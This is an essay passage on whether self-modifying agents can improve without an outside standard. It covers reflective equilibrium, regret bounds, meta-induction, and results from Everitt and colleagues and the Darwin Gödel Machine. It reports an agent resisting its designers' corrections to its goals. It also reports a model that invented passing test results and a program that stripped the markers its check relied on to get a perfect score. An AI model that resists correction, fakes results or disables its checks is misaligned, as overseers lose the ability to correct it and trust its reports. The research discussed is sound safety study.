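More limited proofs remain possible. The device can't prove that everything its successor proves is true, but it might easily prove that the successor never gives more than 10 milligrams of a drug, if the last step in the code blocks any larger dose. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that self-modifying systems be required to supply a proof with each change, so that people can establish properties of the whole system even as it rewrites itself. The usefulness of such a proof depends on the property it establishes, since a program could respect the dose limit and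 still always choose the wrong drug. Engineers usually find out whether a program chooses well by testing it. Self-editing coding programs, like the one Wang, Piękos and colleagues describe in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, also rely on testing.

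## Can a decision procedure improve itself with no outside standard?

Engineers test a self-editing program against something outside it, such as whether its code runs. An agent with no such test can still examine its own methods and change those it judges to be flawed, but whether the changes improve the agent depends on what counts as an improvement.

### Three kinds of improvement

An agent can get better at meeting the standard it already has. The ambulance device can raise its patients' average utility, which was already its goal, from 4.5 to 7.3 by switching from Exact to the combined program. An agent can judge such a change from within, although its verdict will be wrong if its beliefs are. The designer who overestimated how many patients could wait expected Exact to be the better program when it was actually worse.

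An agent can also adopt a new standard because the change is better by its present one. A follower of CDT who expects to face Newcomb's problem adopts Son of CDT in this way. The agent can judge each such change from within, but a series of changes that it approves one at a time can leave it worse off by its original standard. In Pettigrew's calculations, an agent whose risk function has a power of 2 would rather use any power between 1.2 and 2 than keep 2, so it could switch to 1.5. It would then rather use any power between 1.05 and 1.5 than keep 1.5, so it could switch to 1.1. Yet with its original power of 2, it would rather have kept 2 than switched to 1.1.

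Finally, an agent can become better by a standard that depends on neither its old judgment nor its new one. The patient with the horoscope improves in this sense if she starts choosing the medicine that works for the illness she really has. She might do this by thinking harder, if some of her other methods are good. But she can't confirm that she has improved from her credences alone, because they already imply that she is almost certainly right.

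### Revising one's rules from within

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the classic defence of revision from within in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He argued that rules of inference are justified by their agreement with the particular inferences people accept, and that those inferences are justified by their agreement with the rules. People reach this agreement by amending any rule that leads to an inference they are unwilling to accept, and giving up any inference that breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. Goodman admitted that this was circular but considered the circle virtuous. John Rawls, who used the same method in ethics, later called the resulting agreement *reflective equilibrium*.

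The method can reveal real faults. The patient who follows maximin might notice that it makes her prefer a certain £1 to a 99 per cent chance of £10 trillion. If she is more confident that she should gamble than that maximin is right, she will amend her rule without anyone else having to point out the mistake.

Yudkowsky defends a similar method for reasoning as a whole in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008). He asks whether he should trust his own brain, and proposes to investigate this like any other question, by looking at how well brains work, on which problems, and how they came to exist. He has to use his brain to do this, and would still have to if he handed the question to a computer program, because he would be using his brain to decide to trust the program.

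He doesn't think this justifies every circular argument. Suppose a sheet of paper contains two sentences. One is "Everything on this sheet of paper is true", and the other gives a false mass for the helium atom. Using the first sentence to support the second would be circular, and there is no plausible explanation of how the number could have come to match real helium atoms. By contrast, he can explain how natural selection might have produced brains that learn from experience.

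Philosophers distinguish two kinds of circularity. An argument is *premise-circular* if it assumes its conclusion, as in the example of the sheet of paper. It is *rule-circular* if it uses a rule of inference to support that same rule, as when someone argues that learning from experience will work because it has worked before. A rule can still fail when it is used to assess itself. If learning from experience had a terrible record, someone who learned from experience would conclude that they should stop. But passing this test shows little, since the crystal-gazer could also have seen in her ball that crystal-gazing was unreliable.

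### The reasoner who learns backwards

Yudkowsky also describes the hardest case for his own view. Someone draws nine balls from an urn, three red and six white. If they think the urn-maker picked the chance of red at random, their credence that the next ball is red should be 4/11. If they know the urn began with ten balls of each colour, it should be 7/11, because seven of the eleven remaining balls are red. Expecting red because it has been rare is sensible with this urn, but a *counter-inductive* reasoner thinks this way about everything. Yudkowsky imagines asking such reasoners why they keep using a method that always fails. They reply, "Because it's never worked for us before!", since they take past failure as a reason to expect success.

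This reply is rule-circular in the same way as the usual defence of learning from experience. A counter-inductive reasoner can also be coherent. For example, their credence in red after *r* red balls and *w* white ones could be (*w* + 1)/(*r* + *w* + 2), which is an ordinary formula for learning from experience with the colours swapped. If every ball has a one-third chance of being red, their credence in red will approach 2/3 and their average squared error will approach 0.33. Always saying one half would give a lower error of 0.25, and the error of someone who learns in the ordinary way would approach 0.22.

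The counter-inductive reasoner can keep an accurate record of all this and still see no reason to change. A coherent person with a credence of 2/3 expects a squared error of 0.22 on the next ball, and expects a larger error from any other credence. So the reasoner keeps expecting an error of 0.22, even though the actual average is 0.33.

Reflection can therefore reach a stable end in at least two places, and probably a great many. Yudkowsky himself raises the worry that if someone generated minds at random and let each one reflect until it was satisfied with itself, most of them would presumably be wrong. He answers that human minds are not random, because natural selection would quickly have eliminated brains that learned backwards. This gives people who already learn from experience good reason to be fairly confident in their brains. But all the evidence for natural selection comes from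 experience, and a counter-inductive reasoner could take a long history of failure as a sign that success was due.

Yudkowsky doesn't expect to persuade every possible mind. He thinks people should examine their methods with the best tools they have, fix any faults they find, and repeat the process with the improved methods. There seems to be no alternative, but how well this works depends on what a person starts with. He points out that people who lose their religion usually do so from inside it, when they notice that their prayers go unanswered or that the creation story doesn't make sense. They can do this because they also have ordinary standards of evidence, which their faith fails to meet. Someone with several partly independent methods can use one to catch another's errors, but the counter-inductive reasoner judges everything, including its own record, by a single method, so it has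 no other way to detect that method's errors.

### Fitting a theory to one's verdicts

Decision theorists often proceed much as Goodman recommended. They consider cases such as Newcomb's problem, decide what a rational person would do in each, and look for a theory that gives the same answers. The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni argues in *How to not do decision theory backwards* that this gets the order of justification wrong.

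DiGiovanni imagines a friend who plays an unfamiliar dice game in a casino. The rules are too complicated for the friend to work out the odds, but playing seems very intuitive, so the friend concludes that winning must be fairly likely. This is backwards, since the odds should determine whether to play. DiGiovanni thinks philosophers make the same mistake when they adopt a theory because it recommends the acts they already favour. To judge that one should do something is to claim that there are good reasons for doing it, so the judgment can't itself be one of those reasons.

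DiGiovanni applies this to cases like the one about chewing gum. Most people feel strongly that the agent should chew, apparently because decisions aren't about arranging to receive good news. But many of the same people feel that someone playing against an exact copy of herself should cooperate, and the obvious reason is that her cooperation guarantees the copy's. This looks a lot like arranging to receive good news. Functional decision theory supports both judgments by treating the agent as an algorithm that runs in several places at once. DiGiovanni would accept this if there were independent grounds for thinking that people are algorithms. He objects to adopting that view of oneself just because it gives the desired answer about the copy.

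DiGiovanni rejects only the reading of reflective equilibrium on which a judgment about a case directly supports a theory. He takes this to be the dominant reading. His criticism does not apply to another reading, on which judgments about cases may help a person discover reasons, and the person then assesses those reasons on their own merits.

DiGiovanni grants that an intuition can be evidence even when the person can't explain it, but only if they have had enough feedback to make it reliable. A chess master who senses that a move is bad, without being able to say why, has had that feedback from thousands of games, including some losses. Nobody has a comparable record of sensing hidden reasons in Newcomb's problem and later finding out whether they were there. DiGiovanni says he would change his mind if well-designed studies showed that people's intuitions about such reasons were usually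 correct.

This is a serious objection to relying on brute verdicts, but reflection can still end in just as many places. DiGiovanni's reasons also have to seem compelling to someone, and people disagree about them. Followers of CDT find it obvious that decisions are about causing good outcomes, but followers of EDT don't. His argument may also remove some of the checks an agent could have used on itself. He says it arguably undermines most Dutch book arguments, which criticize people for the pattern of their choices without identifying anything wrong with a particular belief or preference. The same reasoning would count against Pettigrew's test, since the investor may have reasons she finds compelling for both her instructions and her later choice, even though the two conflict.

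### What feedback adds

Feedback lets an agent compare its methods by their results, which reflection alone doesn't allow. A standard theorem in machine learning gives a precise guarantee.

Suppose a forecaster can consult ten methods of predicting rain. Each morning, every method gives a probability, and she announces a weighted average of them. Each evening, she sees whether it rained and gives each method a loss between 0 and 1, such as its squared error. She starts with a weight of 1 for every method and, after each day, multiplies its weight by *e*^(−*η* × its loss). The number *η* (eta) controls how fast she learns. Her *regret* is her own total loss minus the total loss of whichever method turns out to have been best. If she chooses *η* well, her average regret over *T* days with *n* methods is at most

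√(ln *n* / 2*T*).

For ten methods and 1,000 days, this is √(2.303/2,000), or about 0.034 a day.

The proof follows the total weight of all the methods, which starts at *n*. Let *L* be her total loss and *L*\* the best method's. At the end, the total weight can't be less than the best method's own weight, which is *e*^(−*ηL*\*). Each day, the total weight is multiplied by at most *e*^(−*η* × her loss that day + *η*²/8), because the losses lie between 0 and 1 and her forecast is an average. Putting these facts together gives

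*e*^(−*ηL*\*) ≤ *n* × *e*^(−*ηL* + *Tη*²/8),

which rearranges to *L* − *L*\* ≤ (ln *n*)/*η* + *ηT*/8. The right-hand side is smallest when *η* = √(8 ln *n* / *T*), where it equals √(*T* ln *n* / 2). Dividing by *T* gives the bound. In the example, *η* is about 0.136, so a method that is completely wrong one day loses about 13 per cent of its weight.

This proof doesn't require the future to resemble the past. The bound holds for every sequence of weather, even one that an enemy chooses after seeing her forecast. It also grows slowly as methods are added. With a million methods instead of ten, the bound for 1,000 days rises only to 0.083.

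The counter-inductive reasoner can follow this proof as well as anyone. If they include their own method among the ten, they can be sure that switching to the weighted average will add at most 0.034 a day to their loss. This is a much better argument for switching than saying that learning from experience has worked. They may still not be persuaded, because by their own credences their method is the best of the ten, so they expect to lose a little by switching. Switching would protect them if they are wrong about their method, but they have to use the decision procedure they already have to decide whether that protection is worth the small expected loss.

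The forecaster also needs things she can't get by reflecting. Someone has to give her the list of methods and a way to score them, and the results have to come from the weather. If the best of her ten methods has an average loss of 0.6, the theorem guarantees only that hers won't exceed 0.634. The theorem also compares the methods on days that actually happened, and she learns how all ten did, no matter which one she followed. AIXI, by contrast, sees only the payout of the slot machine it plays, and it believes that a single play of the other one could ruin it forever.

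### Schurz's answer to Hume

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz uses results of this kind to reply to David Hume, who argued in the eighteenth century that nobody can justify learning from experience without relying on experience. Schurz accepts that nobody can prove that learning from experience is reliable, but he tries to prove the weaker claim that a certain way of choosing among methods is the best available, whether or not any of them is reliable.

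Schurz's *meta-inductivist* tracks how well every accessible method has predicted so far and gives more weight to those that have done better. In the long run, she does at least as well as the best of them in any possible world. If the crystal-gazer really could see the future, the meta-inductivist would come to follow her predictions. Schurz adds that ordinary learning from experience has in fact had the best record so far, so a meta-inductivist should rely on it for now. This second step uses experience, but he thinks it avoids circularity because the rule for using experience rests on a mathematical proof.

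The argument is a considerable achievement because it doesn't need a premise that Hume would have rejected. But the proof covers only methods whose predictions the meta-inductivist can see, so it doesn't show whether a better method exists that nobody has thought of. It also concerns averages over long periods. A regret of 0.034 a day over 1,000 days adds up to 34 units, which could all come from the 34 days that mattered most to her. The theorem offers very little to someone who has to make one important prediction tomorrow, though it is hard to name a rule that would guarantee more.

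### Learning which advice to take

Regret is harder to define for choices than for forecasts, because an option's results may depend on whether the agent takes it. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example in which a safe option always pays 0.5, and another option pays 1 if the agent's program selects the safe option and nothing otherwise. An agent that always plays safe gets 0.5 each time but can say that the other option would have paid 1. An agent that takes the other option gets nothing, when playing safe would have paid 0.5. Unless the agent can choose at random, it has a regret of 0.5 in every round, whichever option it takes.

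They therefore ignore what the untaken options would have paid and judge advice only by rewards the agent actually receives. Their agent faces a series of decisions and has a list of *hypotheses*, each of which recommends an option and estimates the reward for taking it. They call this estimate the hypothesis's promise. The agent makes its own estimate too, and it must meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates must not be higher on average than the rewards it gets.
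- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by taking its advice, and may go on rejecting it only if its rewards fall further and further short of its promises.

Both conditions are needed. An agent that didn't have to test could avoid overestimating by always estimating zero reward, and still choose badly forever. If it were allowed to overestimate, it could avoid all tests by always estimating the maximum reward.

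Oesterheld and his colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. In each round, every hypothesis recommends an option and bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation, then subtracts the bid from that hypothesis's wealth and adds the actual reward. Suppose the agent can repeatedly choose between a certain reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to a binary digit of pi too remote for it to calculate. A hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises 0.9 will win at first. But the digits average 0.5, so it loses about 0.4 on average each time it pays its full promise, and before long it can't outbid a hypothesis that recommends the certain 0.6. Every hypothesis also receives a small, shrinking allowance, so even bad ones are eventually tested again.

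If some option guarantees a certain reward and such an agent can easily identify it, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least that high. The agent also learns to value unpredictable digits at their average, and to take one box in Newcomb's problem, since the hypothesis that recommends one-boxing correctly predicts a large reward. A two-boxer will object that this compares full boxes with empty ones, so the result can't settle how to score decision theories.

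The theory goes further than most towards an agent that can evaluate its own methods with limited computing power, but the agent gets its rewards and its list of hypotheses from outside. It also needs slightly more computing power than the hypotheses it judges, so the list can't include every hypothesis as powerful as the agent itself. All the theory's guarantees apply in the limit, so the agent must eventually value a remote digit of pi correctly but may be wildly wrong for the first million rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could tell an agent how to make the best use of ten hours of computing on any problem it might meet.

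### Judging changes by present or future goals

So far, the agent has been able to change its methods while someone else measured its success. An agent that can rewrite itself completely could also change what it counts as success. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines when it would want to.

In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface, and its utility depends on winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives everything the maximum score. Suppose it now wins half its games, a win is worth 1, and each later game counts nine tenths as much as the one before. Winning every game from now on would be worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and winning half is worth 5. If the agent makes the change, it will stop trying and win no games.

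| Agent | Judges later games by | Expects later moves to come from | Value of the change | Value of no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future goals | Either version of itself | **10** | 5 |
| Ignorant | Its present goals | Its present self | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Its present goals | Its future self | 0 | **5** |

The hedonistic agent makes the change because its future self will value every game highly. The ignorant agent doesn't realize that a new utility function would affect how it plays, so it is indifferent and might make the change by accident. Only the realistic agent keeps its original goals. Everitt and his colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with the best possible policy, every later version will also choose as well as possible by the original goals. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent foresees the effects of its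 changes and judges them by its current utility function.

Such foresight would help the agent that drifted from a power of 2 to a power of 1.1, since it could see where the first change would lead. But it protects bad goals as firmly as good ones. Everitt and colleagues point out that if the designers made a mistake in the original utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. An agent designed to learn its goals gradually may rewrite itself to stop learning, or to stop exploring, because exploring usually lowers expected utility. Losing exploration would remove the remedy for an agent with a dogmatic prior like AIXI's. The theorem also doesn't prevent the agent from hacking the chess program to report false wins, since that changes what the agent observes but not its goals.

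### Small mistakes that grow

The realistic agent also has to choose perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens if it falls slightly short. They call an agent an *ε-optimizer* if the expected utility of its choice is always within *ε* (epsilon) of the best available, counting future utility at a discount. If each step counts *γ* (gamma) times as much as the one before, and each step's utility is between 0 and 1, then by step *t* a self-modifying agent may be losing as much as

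min(*ε*/*γ*^(*t*−1), 1/(1 − *γ*)).

This is the difference in expected utility from step *t* onwards between what the agent gets and what its original policy would have got. The formula follows from the agent discounting future utility, so that a loss of *δ* measured at step *t* counts for only *γ*^(*t*−1) × *δ* at step 1. If that is below *ε*, the agent may accept it as a small mistake.

Suppose *γ* is 0.9 and *ε* is 0.1, so the most any agent could get is 10 and this agent's first choice is within 1 per cent of that. The agent might still rewrite itself into a version that performs slightly worse at first and is useless later.

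| Step | Greatest possible loss from then on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 0.29 |
| 21 | 0.82 |
| 31 | 2.36 |
| 41 | 6.77 |
| 45 | 10 |

An agent that makes equally small mistakes but can't rewrite itself never loses more than 0.1, because it still follows the same policy at step 45.

Mistaken knowledge is less dangerous in this respect. An agent that optimizes perfectly but misjudges each step's utility by up to 0.01 loses at most 0.2 in the example, whether at step 1 or step 45. A similar bound holds for an agent whose beliefs about its environment are slightly wrong. Such agents may choose badly, but they see no benefit in becoming worse by their own standards, so the loss doesn't grow. The patient with the horoscope would keep her credence of 0.99 and her ability to act on it. That is safer than losing the ability, but it doesn't help her if she has Illness 2.

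Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases and that real agents may do much better. Their result also matters only to someone who cares about step 45 more than the agent did at step 1. If the discount expresses what everyone really wants, the total loss is never more than 0.1. But designers may add a discount just to make planning easier, and then the danger is real. Tětek and colleagues doubt that knowing about its own imperfection would necessarily help an agent guard against this, because its thinking about the problem would be subject to the same errors.

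### Tests in place of proofs

The original Gödel machine avoided bad rewrites by requiring a proof that each one was useful. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. An imperfect test can still help. If half of an agent's proposed changes gain 1 unit and half lose 1, accepting all of them gains nothing on average. Using a test that is right 60 per cent of the time gains an average of (0.5 × 0.6) − (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.1 units per proposal. A test that just repeats the judgment behind each proposal accepts them all, so the average gain is still zero.

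Their system starts with one simple program that uses a language model to write code. The model never changes. In each round, the system picks a program from its archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. The chosen program reads the logs of its past attempts at a set of coding tasks, proposes a new feature for itself and edits its own code to add it. The system then tests the new version and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Keeping weaker versions was useful, because the best program's ancestors included two that had scored lower than their parents.

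Zhang and colleagues ran this for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench, which consists of real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages. They also tested the best programs with other language models and on the benchmark that the system hadn't used.

| Test | Original program | Best new program |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
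| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, using o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Developed on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Developed on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The system did worse when the original program made all the edits and when the system kept only the latest version. The first comparison is the best evidence that the programs got better at improving themselves and not only at the tasks. The last two rows suggest that much of the skill developed on SWE-bench was general, while the skill developed on Polyglot carried over only slightly.

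The Polyglot result also shows why one should test a winner again on new tasks. The best program scored 38.0 per cent on the 50 tasks that the system used to compare programs, but 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. A score from 50 tasks can easily be off by 7 percentage points through luck, and the highest of many such scores tends to be a lucky one.

These programs relied on an outside standard to improve. People chose the benchmarks, and the system couldn't alter the tests, the archive or the way it selected parents. It also relied on the assumption that a program that solves coding tasks well will be good at rewriting itself. Later systems relax some of these conditions. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the productivity of all of a program's descendants. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes other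 systems, such as Hyperagents, that can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

### How good is the test?

A benchmark is an outside standard for the program, but it can be flawed. In February 2026, OpenAI advised others to stop relying on SWE-bench Verified, the version of SWE-bench that it had released and that the experiment used. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated, meaning that language models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI also audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page that tracks results on the benchmark, now labels it "Flawed".

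These problems weaken the evidence from the Darwin Gödel Machine but don't invalidate it. The old and new programs used the same language model, so memorization alone can't explain a rise from 20 to 50 per cent, although better tools might have helped the model use what it had memorized. The gain on Polyglot, which models were less likely to have seen in training, is also somewhat reassuring. The faulty tests are more worrying for a system that runs much longer, because a program that selects its changes by a faulty test will eventually learn the test's faults.

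Replacing the test is only a temporary solution. OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and within eight months the best models' scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent. OpenAI then audited that benchmark for flaws too.

Zhang and her colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which a program tampered with the check. With very long inputs, the language model sometimes produced fake tool output. In one case, it wrote that six tests had passed and that the problem was fixed, but it hadn't run any tests. To discourage this, the researchers had the software insert markers whenever the model really used a tool. The model lost points if the markers appeared in its ordinary text, because that meant it was imitating a tool. The system then had 150 rounds in which to raise its score, which had a maximum of 2.

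One program scored 1.67 without cheating, for example by deleting invented results from the model's text. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two changes by removing the markers from its own code, against instructions, so the check had nothing to detect and the model could go on inventing results. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the programs while the programs rewrote themselves, and found that this kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible. But the markers were in code that the programs could edit, so one of them could defeat the check without seeing it.
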